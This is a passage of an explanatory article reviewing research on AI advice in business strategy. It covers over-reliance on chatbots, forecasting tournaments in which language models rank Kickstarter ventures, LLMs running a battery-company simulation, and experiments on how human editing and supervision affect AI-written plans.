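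Participants' attitude to AI, measured in a survey a week earlier, was the strongest predictor of their performance. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate, while people who favoured automation relied on it too much. But attitudes were not randomly assigned, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read. Their advantage would also shrink if the AI made fewer mistakes, because there would be fewer to catch.

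Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using intuition or deliberation. Psychologists often call these System 1 and System 2, and Shaw and Nave propose adding a System 3 for artificial thinking that happens outside the brain. They ran three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 participants made nearly 10,000 decisions in total, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). The AI was GPT-4o, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

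The participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. The researchers controlled whether the chatbot gave right or wrong answers. Participants with access to the chatbot did better than those without it when its answers were right, and worse when they were wrong.

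Anyone who sensibly trusts a usually reliable adviser will do worse when it is wrong, so that pattern alone does not prove carelessness. The result is still troubling because the puzzles are so easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, which takes a few seconds to see. Nobody can check a market-entry plan that quickly, but a board has far more at stake than someone solving puzzles for a study and should be willing to spend longer checking.

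Another set of experiments let people decline to answer. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reports on work by the psychologist Valerio Capraro and his coauthors, who asked about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose six questions that the AI model almost always got wrong. People working alone answered correctly 27.5% of the time, while those with access to the AI did so 9.2% of the time and were about two and a half times as confident. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions and people with AI declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

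Because the researchers picked questions on which the model fails, these figures do not measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. The disappearance of "I don't know" answers still matters for planning, because the equivalent in strategy is to wait or run a test, which can be the best option. The oven maker would run the distributor trial because nobody yet knows whether Polish bakeries will buy. A confident AI recommendation to build or to stay out might make the trial look unnecessary.

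### Which adviser was wrong?

Most of these experiments ask separate questions with answers the researchers know, whereas strategic decisions build on one another and their results arrive late. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied decisions of this kind with a naval battle game. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, the player decided how many of five aircraft would attack the enemy's carrier and how many would defend the player's own region. One AI adviser made recommendations about attack and another about defence. Both were small systems trained by playing the game, not language models. Each player completed six games, and the researchers analysed data from 26 players.

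Players changed their approach more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often failed to identify which of their decisions had caused the bad result. They tended to blame one of the two advisers, frequently the wrong one, and then revised decisions that had little to do with the loss.

The experiment's design made blame especially hard to assign. The advisers were well trained for the medium and hard games but poorly trained for the easy ones, so players could lose with a good adviser or win with a bad one. A poor strategy can likewise succeed in a real market during a boom. The study had 26 players, all of whom played video games and were aged 39 or younger, so it is better evidence that this kind of confusion occurs than of how common it is.

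Feedback in the game came only a few minutes late, but a strategist may wait years for it. Suppose the oven maker uses one AI system to forecast Polish demand and another to estimate the cost of servicing ovens there, and the venture loses money after three years. The cause could be weak demand, high service costs or an ineffective sales manager. If the board blames the demand forecast when the cost estimate was at fault, it will drop the accurate system and keep using the inaccurate one for the next country.

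Even when a firm has only one adviser and knows what caused each outcome, it needs many decisions to learn how reliable that adviser is. Suppose a board wants to know whether an AI is right 75% of the time or only 60%. It needs clear results from about 60 recommendations to have an 80% chance of recognising the more accurate AI, with a 5% risk of mistaking the less accurate one for it. A firm that sets prices weekly would have those results in 14 months, but one that enters two markets a year would need 30 years, by which time the AI would be obsolete. Managers therefore cannot rely on experience to correct too much or too little trust in strategic advice.

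### What reduces over-reliance

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* tested this and similar designs, called *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt the habit of accepting an answer at once. These designs led to less over-reliance than simply showing people an explanation. People liked the most effective designs least, which may be why few products use them. Some evaluators in Lane and colleagues' study suggested the same approach for MIT Solve, although it would take more of their time.

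Deciding first does not guarantee that people will resist bad AI advice. The managers who forecast Nvidia's share price committed to a figure before consulting ChatGPT, and it still swayed them. A first answer gives people something to compare with the AI's, but they may abandon it too easily. It is most useful as a record of what the person knew beforehand, especially if a board has to explain why it changed its mind.

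There is little evidence on how showing an AI's uncertainty affects planning. Parakh and Feigh displayed the advisers' confidence to half of their players but pooled the two groups for analysis, so the study does not isolate the display's effect. The MIT research that Sky News Arabia describes links well-calibrated trust in the AI to a further gain of 2.6 percentage points on physics, mathematics and ethics questions, but an uncertainty display may or may not produce such trust.

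Lane and colleagues warn that the percentages GPT-4 gave for each entry reflected learned patterns for expressing certainty rather than true probabilities. Including such a figure in a plan, such as a "70% chance of success", could make over-reliance worse.

The clearest result on accountability comes from research on older automation. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors in a simulated flight task when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. It is reasonable to expect some benefit in planning too, but a firm has to choose what managers answer for. Managers who answer for results may wait years for a judgement that depends partly on luck. A board could instead ask them, before it votes on a plan, which of the AI's claims they checked and how.

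Paying people to be accurate has not reliably improved how they use AI advice. Beck and colleagues found no consistent benefit from bonuses. In the film experiments, small rewards and penalties made people more cautious but did not remove the AI's influence. Bonuses can even discourage people from scrutinising the AI. When lenders in Chan's study earned bonuses for loans that were repaid, they sought the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, apparently because they preferred not to know how it treated women and minorities.

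Rewards for catching errors also become more expensive as AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes an analysis of this problem by the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. In a simple version, a check takes a manager time and effort worth *c*, and the AI is wrong with probability *e*. A bonus paid only for errors caught must then exceed *c* ÷ *e* to make checking worthwhile, even if checking catches every error. If *c* is 50 euros, the bonus must be above 500 euros when the AI is wrong once in ten times, and above 5,000 euros when it is wrong once in a hundred.

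## Would the AI plan better without the human?

If an AI is seldom wrong and it costs a lot to keep people watchful, a firm may do better to leave them out. An experiment that only compares people with and without AI cannot test this. In the forecasting tournament reported in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, people and AI models ranked 30 new ventures by how much money they would raise. The best human ranking had a correlation of 0.45 with the results. Averaging it with the best model's ranking raised the correlation to 0.67, but the model's ranking alone had a correlation of 0.74.

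### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone looked for this pattern across many fields in their 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They took 370 measured effects from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone, and the data are compatible with a shortfall of 0.07 to 0.39.

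Human-AI combinations fell short on tasks that involved choosing, such as making a diagnosis, but did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. This is probably because a person who has to choose can only accept the AI's answer or replace it, while a writer can keep the good parts of a draft and fix the rest. However, only about a tenth of the effects came from creative tasks, and the average gain on those was not clearly above zero. Strategy involves both kinds of work, since someone writes the plan and a board then approves or rejects it.

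People and AI together did better than either alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was already better. As models improve, adding people should therefore make the results worse on more tasks, unless people also get better at knowing when to step in.

The comparison is demanding because it sets the human-AI combination against whichever of the two did better alone. A firm often has to choose before it knows which that will be. In the BCG strategy case, GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand when it worked alone, so a firm that had handed it the decision would have done worse than one that let its consultants use the AI. A combination that does slightly worse than the better of the two may still be the safer choice when a firm can't tell which that will be.

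### Business plans by GPT-3.5

In an early test of AI working largely alone on strategy, Csaszar and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. They obtained 309 applications to a European start-up accelerator, which gave each accepted company 30,000 euros and other support. They randomly picked five accepted and five rejected applications that were complete and in English. For each one, they gave GPT-3.5 the entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the solution, the market analysis and the plan for reaching customers.

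The 250 evaluators had investing experience. They each read one version of all ten plans without knowing who had written it. On average, they rated the AI's versions 0.14 standard deviations higher than the entrepreneurs' versions. They recommended 57% of the entrepreneurs' versions for the accelerator and were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend the AI's. The AI's advantage in ratings was 0.29 standard deviations for the five rejected applications and zero for the five accepted ones.

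The researchers corrected the entrepreneurs' spelling and grammar, but the AI's smoother writing could still explain an advantage of this size. The experiment covered only ten businesses, however many people rated them. The AI also relied on an entrepreneur to find a problem worth solving, which may be the hardest part.

In a second study, GPT-3.5 scored 138 plans from a business school's start-up competition, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the average scores of the investors who judged them. Csaszar and colleagues point out that individual investors' scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with one another. That comparison makes the AI look better than it should, because an average of about four judges contains less random error than one judge's score. Still, a standard formula suggests that the average scores of a second panel of four such investors would have had a correlation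 of about 0.57 with the first panel's, only slightly higher than GPT-3.5's. Neither study followed the companies afterwards, so we don't know whether the investors were right.

### Thirty ventures with unknown results

Past companies are a poor test of an AI's foresight. If researchers ask a model in 2025 whether a start-up founded in 2019 will succeed, its training data may include the answer. Researchers call this *training-data leakage*. Removing the company's name doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may still identify the company from its product. Researchers can avoid leakage by testing the model on events that happen after its training, since the training data cannot contain the results.

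Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, who ran the venture tournament, went further by using projects that were still raising money, so nobody could look up the final amounts either. They chose 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter that launched after the models' training data ended and sought at least $10,000. Everyone judged the same 500-word summaries, written by GPT-5, which left out each project's name and the money it had raised so far. The judging took place between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers publicly archived the predictions before the results were known.

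Each of 19 models compared 30 projects in pairs, seeing every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. For each comparison, the model wrote a short analysis and named the project it expected to raise more. The researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons they won. They also recruited managers through Prolific, who judged only three pairs each. After excluding managers who failed attention checks or seemed to have used AI, they pooled the choices of the remaining 346 into a single ranking.

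Finally, three investors ranked all 30 projects on paper, while on camera and without using any technology. They were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme who had worked in fields such as venture capital, investment banking and consulting.

The main score was Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank, and *n* is the number of projects. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings score 0 on average. The researchers also counted how many pairs each judge had put in the right order. Their last measure took the money raised by a judge's top five picks as a share of the money raised by the true top five.

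| Judge | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | 83% or more |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random choice | 0 | 50% | 19% |

Gemini's lead over the pooled managers is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and because Gemini was the best of 19 models, luck probably raised its score somewhat. But the 19 models averaged 0.51, slightly above the best investor, even though some were small and fairly weak. Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest on a second set of 26 projects, which no humans judged, though their scores were somewhat lower.

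The article's introduction says that the best human ordered roughly 60% of pairs correctly, and Smelser (2026), in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, repeats that figure. The article's detailed results give 67%, which fits a correlation of 0.45 better. The AI's lead over the best human was therefore about 12 percentage points, not 19.

A simple rule would have done as well as the best investor. The article lists each project and how much it raised. Thirteen were physical products, such as a vacuum cleaner, and 17 were apps, websites or other software. Someone who always preferred a physical product to software, and tossed a coin when both projects were of the same kind, would on average have ordered about 69% of the pairs correctly. This suggests that part of the task was knowing what Kickstarter's backers like to buy, and that Gemini's real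 achievement was the 10 points it scored above the rule. It does not prove that the investors should have known the rule, because such rules are easy to find after seeing the results.

The managers ranked the projects badly but did very well at picking the ones that raised the most money. This is because two projects, a finger-worn computer controller and the vacuum cleaner, raised $911,000 of the $1.17 million that went to the top five. A judge who put both in their own top five scored at least 78% on this measure, however badly they ranked the rest. The pooled managers would have been about as useful as the better models to an investor who funds five ventures, but little better than chance for a firm choosing between two ordinary options.

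Csaszar and his coauthors warn of an "augmentation trap", in which people with the final say worsen the forecasts of a more accurate AI. But their evidence comes from averaging separate rankings, and no one in the study could discuss a venture with the AI. An equal average is also crude, because it gives a weak forecaster as much weight as a strong one. Smelser quotes Csaszar as saying that the result is not yet strategy's "chess moment", a reference to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the world champion Garry Kasparov. Strategy has no world champion to compare an AI with, and three investors are a small sample of human talent.

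### Eight years at a battery company

The tournament required one forecast per pair and no management afterwards. Allen and McDonald tested whether models could make a series of connected decisions. They had 34 models, 21 commercial and 13 open, run the battery maker in the Back Bay Battery game. Each simulated year, a program sent the model the sales figures, customer preferences and market news that a human player would see. The model replied with an explanation of its reasoning and 14 numbers that set prices, sales forecasts and research spending.

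Leakage was a risk here too, because business schools have used the game for years. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win it, four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials. They therefore renamed the company, its products and its customers, and rewrote the introduction. None of the six could give useful advice about the disguised game, although a model might still recognise the structure of the problem.

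The human benchmark came from 249 second-year MBA students at a leading American university, who played between 2018 and 2025. Allen and McDonald counted only their first full attempts, which took one to two hours each. The students had an advantage because they were taking a course on how new technologies displace old ones, which is what happens in the game. Some who played from 2023 onwards may have used AI against instructions, but excluding those years barely changes the comparison.

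Allen and McDonald scaled profit, revenue and final sales of the new technology from 0 (worst run) to 1 (best run) and averaged the three. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored well below the students' average. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025, came first, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all above the students' average. The open models generally did much worse than the commercial ones.

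Several newer and generally more capable models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below both these models and the students. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned high profits from the old battery but invested little in its replacement. In one run, GPT-5 stopped research on the new technology because of its "long lead times". Allen and McDonald see this as a weakness in handling uncertainty, since the models chose a business with known returns over one that might pay off much later.

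The evidence for this weakness is mixed. In the main version of the game, players are fired if they make heavy losses or their sales fall far short of forecast, and some of the newer models lost points because they were fired early. In a version without firing, most of the newer models still neglected the new technology, but GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, came first. Without firing, o3-mini did noticeably worse. Its success in the main version had come partly from cautious pricing, which helped it avoid being fired, and it had often invested very little in the new technology.

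The models may also have been pursuing a different goal. The instructions did not say whether to maximise profit, revenue or growth, and a model that chose profit would lose points on the other two measures. Allen and McDonald checked this by telling the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the old business profitable. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, so a different goal can't be the whole explanation. But o3-mini did much worse, because it overspent on the new technology and was fired. Since one added sentence can change the results this much, a manager who tries a single prompt may learn little about how good a model is at strategy.

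The game also has only one scenario, in which the new technology can succeed. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a player who seems far-sighted judged this case correctly or always backs new technology. To find out, they would need versions of the game in which the new battery never works.

### What newer models change

Forecasting tournaments give the best recent evidence on AI working alone, because they repeat similar tests as models improve. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. By that summer the gap was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). As late as February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake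 the professionals by mid-2027.

When Wilson ranked everyone individually, human professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Adding more AI systems did not help, as a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. This agrees with the venture tournament, where mixing weak judges with strong ones usually lowered accuracy, whether the weak ones were human or not.

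Other contests have had similar results. An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and another came second, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own benchmark ("superforecasters" are people with outstanding forecasting records). Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It fairly objects that contests with short-term questions support only limited conclusions.

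AI may have beaten the humans in the venture tournament partly because they were weaker forecasters than the professionals on Metaculus. In mid-2025, those professionals were still far ahead of AI, yet a few months later models from that year beat managers and MBA-trained investors at ranking ventures, although the tasks differ. AI has since roughly caught up with the professionals too, so a firm can no longer assume that better human forecasters would beat it.

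Stronger models could overturn several of the older findings on AI and planning:

- GPT-3.5 wrote plans that were no better than those of successful accelerator applicants. A model of late 2026 might well beat them, at least in investors' ratings.
- GPT-4 led BCG's consultants to the wrong brand because it missed details in the interviews. A model that reads them correctly would turn the same tendency to follow AI into an advantage.
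- The weakness that Allen and McDonald found may already be disappearing, given GPT-5.2's result. But newer models had done worse before, so somebody has to run the test again.

Findings about people are likely to last longer than findings about AI models, because a better model doesn't make a tired director read more carefully, and fluent prose will still impress the people who rate plans.

Strategy also requires conditional forecasts, whereas most of the forecasts in the contests were unconditional. The director of the Swedish oven maker, for example, needs to know what will happen to profits *if* the firm enters Poland. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it, about a year before the article appeared. Experts there expect gradual improvement but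 think AI is still behind the best human forecasters on these questions.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose firms tend to enter Poland when their home sales are booming. A model could correctly predict high profits for firms that enter, even if most of those profits came from the boom at home. The director needs to know how entering would itself affect profits, but nobody can observe what the same firm would have earned by staying out. Researchers at the institute are therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the results. They will find long-term forecasts harder to test, because they would have to wait decades for the outcomes.

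### From a scored task to a firm's strategy

An AI planner that forecasts well may still make poor choices. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, had 56 agents bet on football World Cup matches and recorded their reasoning. In 24% of bets, the agents went against the result their own reasoning favoured most, and 68% of the agents would have ended with more money if they had sized their bets to fit their own probabilities. The company has a commercial reason to publicise such failures, and betting is much simpler than strategy, but the result is still a reason not to judge an AI planner by its forecasts alone. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, similarly suggests that using forecasts may be harder than making them.

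Every contest also needs a definition of winning. On Kickstarter it was money raised, which nobody disputed. In the battery game, Allen and McDonald had to decide how much profit, revenue and new technology should count, and such a decision can determine the winner. Take two invented players, with scores from 0 to 1:

| | Profit | Revenue | New technology | Equal weights | 70% weight on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
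| Player A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Player B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Player B wins if the three goals count equally, and Player A wins if profit counts for 70% and the other two for 15% each. Skill at the game can't determine which weights are right. In the oven firm, a founder about to retire might want steady dividends, while her daughter wants a larger company in ten years and the bank wants its loan repaid. An AI can work out what each of them would gain or lose from entering Poland, and could propose a compromise. But the choice between their interests belongs to the people who have a right to make it, however high the AI's forecasting score.

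Somebody must also answer for the choice. When a model is dismissed in the battery game, the next run begins. If the Polish venture fails, the director has to explain it to the bank and to the people she lays off, and the board can dismiss her. This gives her a reason to ask, before the firm commits, what would happen if the forecast were wrong. She may also have to persuade the service engineers to travel. The judges in the venture tournament had no such responsibilities, since backers decided the results and the judges had no part in carrying out the projects. Csaszar and his coauthors accept that their findings may not apply to decisions such as acquisitions, where much depends on what the firm does afterwards.

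None of this justifies replacing a good forecast with a worse one. If the AI predicts demand in Poland better than the director does, the firm should normally use the AI's figure, whatever the family wants from the business. The owners disagree about how much risk to accept and for whose benefit. If the director dislikes the Polish plan because it would put the founder's pension at risk, she should tell the board that rather than change the demand forecast.

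## Does human review improve an AI-written plan?

A firm that has AI write its plans will usually still want a person to check them. The venture tournament could not show whether this helps, because nobody in it saw the AI's ranking and tried to improve it. Other experiments have tested human oversight, though on tasks far simpler than strategy, and their results depend heavily on what the overseer is allowed to do.

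### Four kinds of oversight

Suppose an AI system has written a plan for the Swedish oven maker to sell in Poland through a distributor. The director could simply approve or reject it. This takes little time and can stop a plan with a fatal flaw, such as reliance on a loan that the bank has already refused. It works less well for smaller flaws, because she has to either accept them or reject the whole plan.

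A reviewer who edits the plan can add a missing step, such as training the distributor's fitters, and keep the rest. She can also delete something important because she doesn't see what it is for. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He and Zhang, 2026) sorts edits by whether they change a plan's meaning or its structure, affect the whole plan or one part, and concern broad steps or details. Correcting one price is fairly safe, but moving the launch forward by three months may disrupt the hiring, the budget and the delivery dates.

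She could also *supervise execution* by checking each action as the AI or the staff carry out the plan. This can catch errors that appear only once the plan is under way, such as an order for the wrong oven model. But it comes too late if the firm has already committed to the wrong country, and it demands steady attention. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. People missed small errors that had large effects when the agent's steps appeared as a long list with summaries.

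Finally, she could *set direction* by telling the AI what to aim for and what limits to respect. This can correct a wrong goal, such as maximising sales when the owners want steady dividends, but because she never looks at the details, she will miss most errors in them.

Reviewing an AI agent's plan may call for different skills from reviewing its finished work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) sets a separate task for each, both done without AI help. People first edit the agent's plan, then criticise a piece of its finished work and write the next instruction.

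### Editing plans for everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested editing and supervision separately and together. The researchers recruited 347 people through Prolific to work with an AI assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo. They excluded 99, mostly for failing attention checks, and analysed the results of the other 248. The assistant wrote a numbered plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. The six tasks were exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

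The experiment had a two-by-two design, with four groups of 60 to 64 people. About half the participants could edit the plan, and the rest had to use it as written. Within each half, some participants then supervised the assistant as it carried out the plan, and could approve each action, give feedback or choose a different action. For the others, the assistant acted alone.

The researchers had chosen three tasks for which the AI's plan was flawless and three for which it was flawed. They scored the plans from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered the whole task with every necessary detail. A plan scored 3 if at least one step would lead to the wrong kind of action, and 2 if it covered the task but broke a formatting rule. That rule mattered because the assistant turned each main step into exactly one action. The currency plan put two trades into one step, so the assistant would make only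 one of them. A tutorial had explained the rule, and participants could fix the plan by splitting the step.

| Task | AI's plan | Edited, AI then acts alone | Edited, person then supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
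| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Editing improved the currency plan, made no clear difference to the credit card plan and made the other four worse. Some harm to the flawless plans was likely because a plan that scores 5 can't improve, but participants who recognised that those plans were good could have left them alone. Participants deleted steps 394 times, more often than they added steps (183) or split them (126), and some complained that the plans were too detailed. They may have cut details that the assistant needed, although these counts don't show which edits made the plans worse.

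Editing probably had a slightly worse effect than the table suggests, because the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans. All four must have been able to edit their plans, since only one of the AI's own plans was that poor.

Editing also did not help people judge whether to trust a plan. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result, and counted trusting a flawless plan or distrusting a flawed one as right. People who could edit were right 50% of the time, and the others 50% or 51%. Trusting every plan would also have been right 50% of the time, since half the plans were flawless. Most people came close to doing that. Among those who could not edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan. He and colleagues had expected editing to make people more critical, as looking for errors in computer code does. Instead,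 it took more mental effort and left people less confident in the plan, but no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

People who supervised the assistant as it carried out the plan caught a different kind of error. The AI's plan for the trip to Japan was flawless, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Editing the plan was unlikely to prevent this error. Without supervision, the assistant completed the task correctly for 6% of people who had not edited the plan and 3% of those who had. With supervision, the figures were 23% and 22%, so more than three-quarters of the people who supervised still got a wrong result.

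Across all six tasks, the assistant got 54% right with no human involvement, 53% with supervision alone, 47% with editing alone and 56% with both. Chance could explain these differences. On the alarm task, however, editing clearly lowered success, from 95% to 75%, when the assistant then acted alone. Losing points on the quality scale did not always do so much harm. The credit card plan scored only 3, but the assistant completed that task correctly 78% of the time without help.

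### Why the average depends on the plans

Whether editing helps on average depends on how many plans are flawed at the start. If *f* is the share of flawed plans, *g* the average gain from editing a flawed plan and *l* the average loss from editing a sound one, then

average change in quality = *f* × *g* − (1 − *f*) × *l*

Editing raises the average score only if the share of flawed plans, *f*, is greater than *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*), where *g* is the average gain from editing a flawed plan and *l* is the average loss from editing a flawless one. In the experiment, *l* was about 0.37 points. If every flawed plan had gained 0.35 points, as the currency plan did, editing would have raised the average once slightly more than half the plans were flawed. But the average gain across all three flawed plans was only 0.02 points, so nearly every plan would have had to be flawed. Only half were, so editing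 lowered the average.

Better models produce fewer flawed plans, so people who keep editing as freely as before will do more harm than good. A model from late 2026 would probably get all six of these plans right.

The calculation gives equal weight to a point lost on a good plan and a point gained on a bad one, which may be wrong for strategy. Suppose one plan in ten would lose the oven maker 6 million euros, and the director catches half of these. Her review then saves an average of 300,000 euros per plan. If her changes to the other nine plans cost 100,000 euros each, the average saving falls to 210,000 euros, so her review is still well worth having even though it makes most plans slightly worse.

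Everyday tasks also differ from strategic decisions in other ways. The instructions contained everything relevant, so participants knew nothing important that the AI didn't and could improve a plan only by spotting mistakes. The director can draw on what she knows about her engineers, bank and customers. But participants could check a plan against a few lines of instructions, which isn't possible with a plan to enter a market. They were also paid just 5 pence for each high-quality plan. The exact scores are therefore a poor guide to how boards would perform. The more general finding, that people may edit a plan without knowing whether it needs editing, is more likely to apply to boards because it fits the earlier evidence on automation bias.

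### People, a language model and an optimisation method

Human input did help in a stock-control experiment reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026). In a classroom, 69 participants managed the stock of three fashion products, using real sales data from the retailer H&M. In each round they decided how many units to order. Unsold stock cost money, and customers who found a product out of stock did not come back to buy it later.

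Participants had help from a conventional optimisation method, which estimates demand from past sales and calculates an order. It works well when demand is stable and deliveries arrive as promised. In two of the arrangements there was also a language model, which saw the method's recommendation along with the product description and the date, and could depart from it. The paper's main results use Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each participant was to play all three products, each under a different division of labour:

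- The person decided, with advice from the optimisation method only.
- The person decided, with advice from the method and the language model, including the model's reasons.
- The language model decided, and the person could give it general guidance every four rounds.

The researchers also ran the method and the language model without people. A score of 1 would mean selling to every customer without ever having stock left over.

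| Who made the decision | Score |
|---|---|
| Optimisation method alone | 0.376 |
| Person, with the method | 0.466 |
| Language model, with the method | 0.482 |
| Language model, with the method and human guidance | 0.464 |
| Person, with the method and the language model | 0.534 |

People who had both kinds of advice and made the final decision did best. They scored about 10% higher than people without the language model or the language model without people, whichever scored higher. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses, and a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0001). The result is an example of complementarity, although the "human-alone" arm in this comparison still had the optimisation method.

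People seem to have added the same kind of judgement as the language model, but at different moments. A quarter of all orders for one pair of trousers never arrived. The optimisation method kept counting these orders as in transit, so it ordered too little. The language model could detect the problem but did not always do so, and in later rounds people ordered more than it recommended. They ordered fewer blazers than the model recommended in summer, and more as autumn approached. People and the model often agreed, but their mistakes differed enough for people to correct some of the model's.

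People also changed the model's orders after sudden jumps in demand, and some of these changes may have been unwise. In a separate simulation, the language model treated one unusually good period as a lasting rise in demand, and people can make the same mistake. The average difference between people's orders and the model's doesn't show which changes raised profits.

An average gain could also arise without anyone doing better than they or the AI could alone. Weak players might copy the AI while strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated the smallest share of people who must have exceeded both. Suppose 70% of people would score 0.5 or less with the better of their own play and the AI's, but only 30% score 0.5 or less when they play with the AI's advice. Then at least 40% must have gained from working with the AI. In symbols, for any score *t*,

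share who gain ≥ (share at or below *t* without combining) − (share at or below *t* when combined)

Using the value of *t* that gave the largest difference, the researchers estimated that at least 30% to 60% of people gained, depending on the product. These minimums are probably too high. They compare each person with the AI's average over 100 runs, and its results varied between runs, so someone who copied every recommendation might beat that average about half the time by luck. The estimated average individual gain was clear only for swimwear. It was slightly negative for blazers and slightly positive for trousers, but both results could be chance. The lost orders occurred only with the trousers, so there is some doubt about them as an explanation.

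Having people set the model's direction did not help. The language model scored 0.464 with human guidance and 0.482 without it, a difference that may be due to chance. Participants gave sensible advice, such as to order more because some deliveries might never arrive. But they could give it only every four rounds, and the model had to turn it into numbers. Baek and colleagues think stronger models or better ways of giving guidance could narrow the gap with direct human control, or even reverse it.

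Stock control gives people much better feedback than strategy does. A player who orders too many blazers sees the unsold stock in the next round and can order fewer.

### Letting the AI narrow the choice

Leaving the final decision entirely to people worked in the inventory game partly because they were nearly as good as the AI. People with only the optimisation method scored 0.466, and the language model scored 0.482. When the AI is much better, letting people overrule it can lead to worse decisions, as the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tried a different division of labour for this case.

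In one study, 1,600 people each played 10 rounds of a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. On each turn, the player chose one burning square to put out, and the fire then spread at random, more easily to squares with more trees. The AI was a neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games, not a language model. It scored every burning square from 0 to 1 for how useful it would be to put out.

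Apart from a small random adjustment, the system blocked every square whose score was more than ε below the best score, and the player chose among the rest without seeing a recommendation. The player could in effect only carry out the AI's choice at ε = 0, and could choose any burning square at ε = 1. Results were best at an ε of about 0.1.

At the best setting, players with AI help lost 29.65% fewer squares to fire than people playing without help, and 2.31% fewer than the AI playing alone.

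The design made it possible for people and the AI to do better together than either could alone, because people did not have to judge when to trust the AI. In most forms of review, a person can replace a good recommendation with a terrible one. Here the system first removed the squares that the AI rated clearly worse, so people chose only among squares with almost equal ratings. For those choices, the ratings helped least and a mistake would usually do little harm. People could still use anything they saw in the pattern of the fire that the AI had missed.

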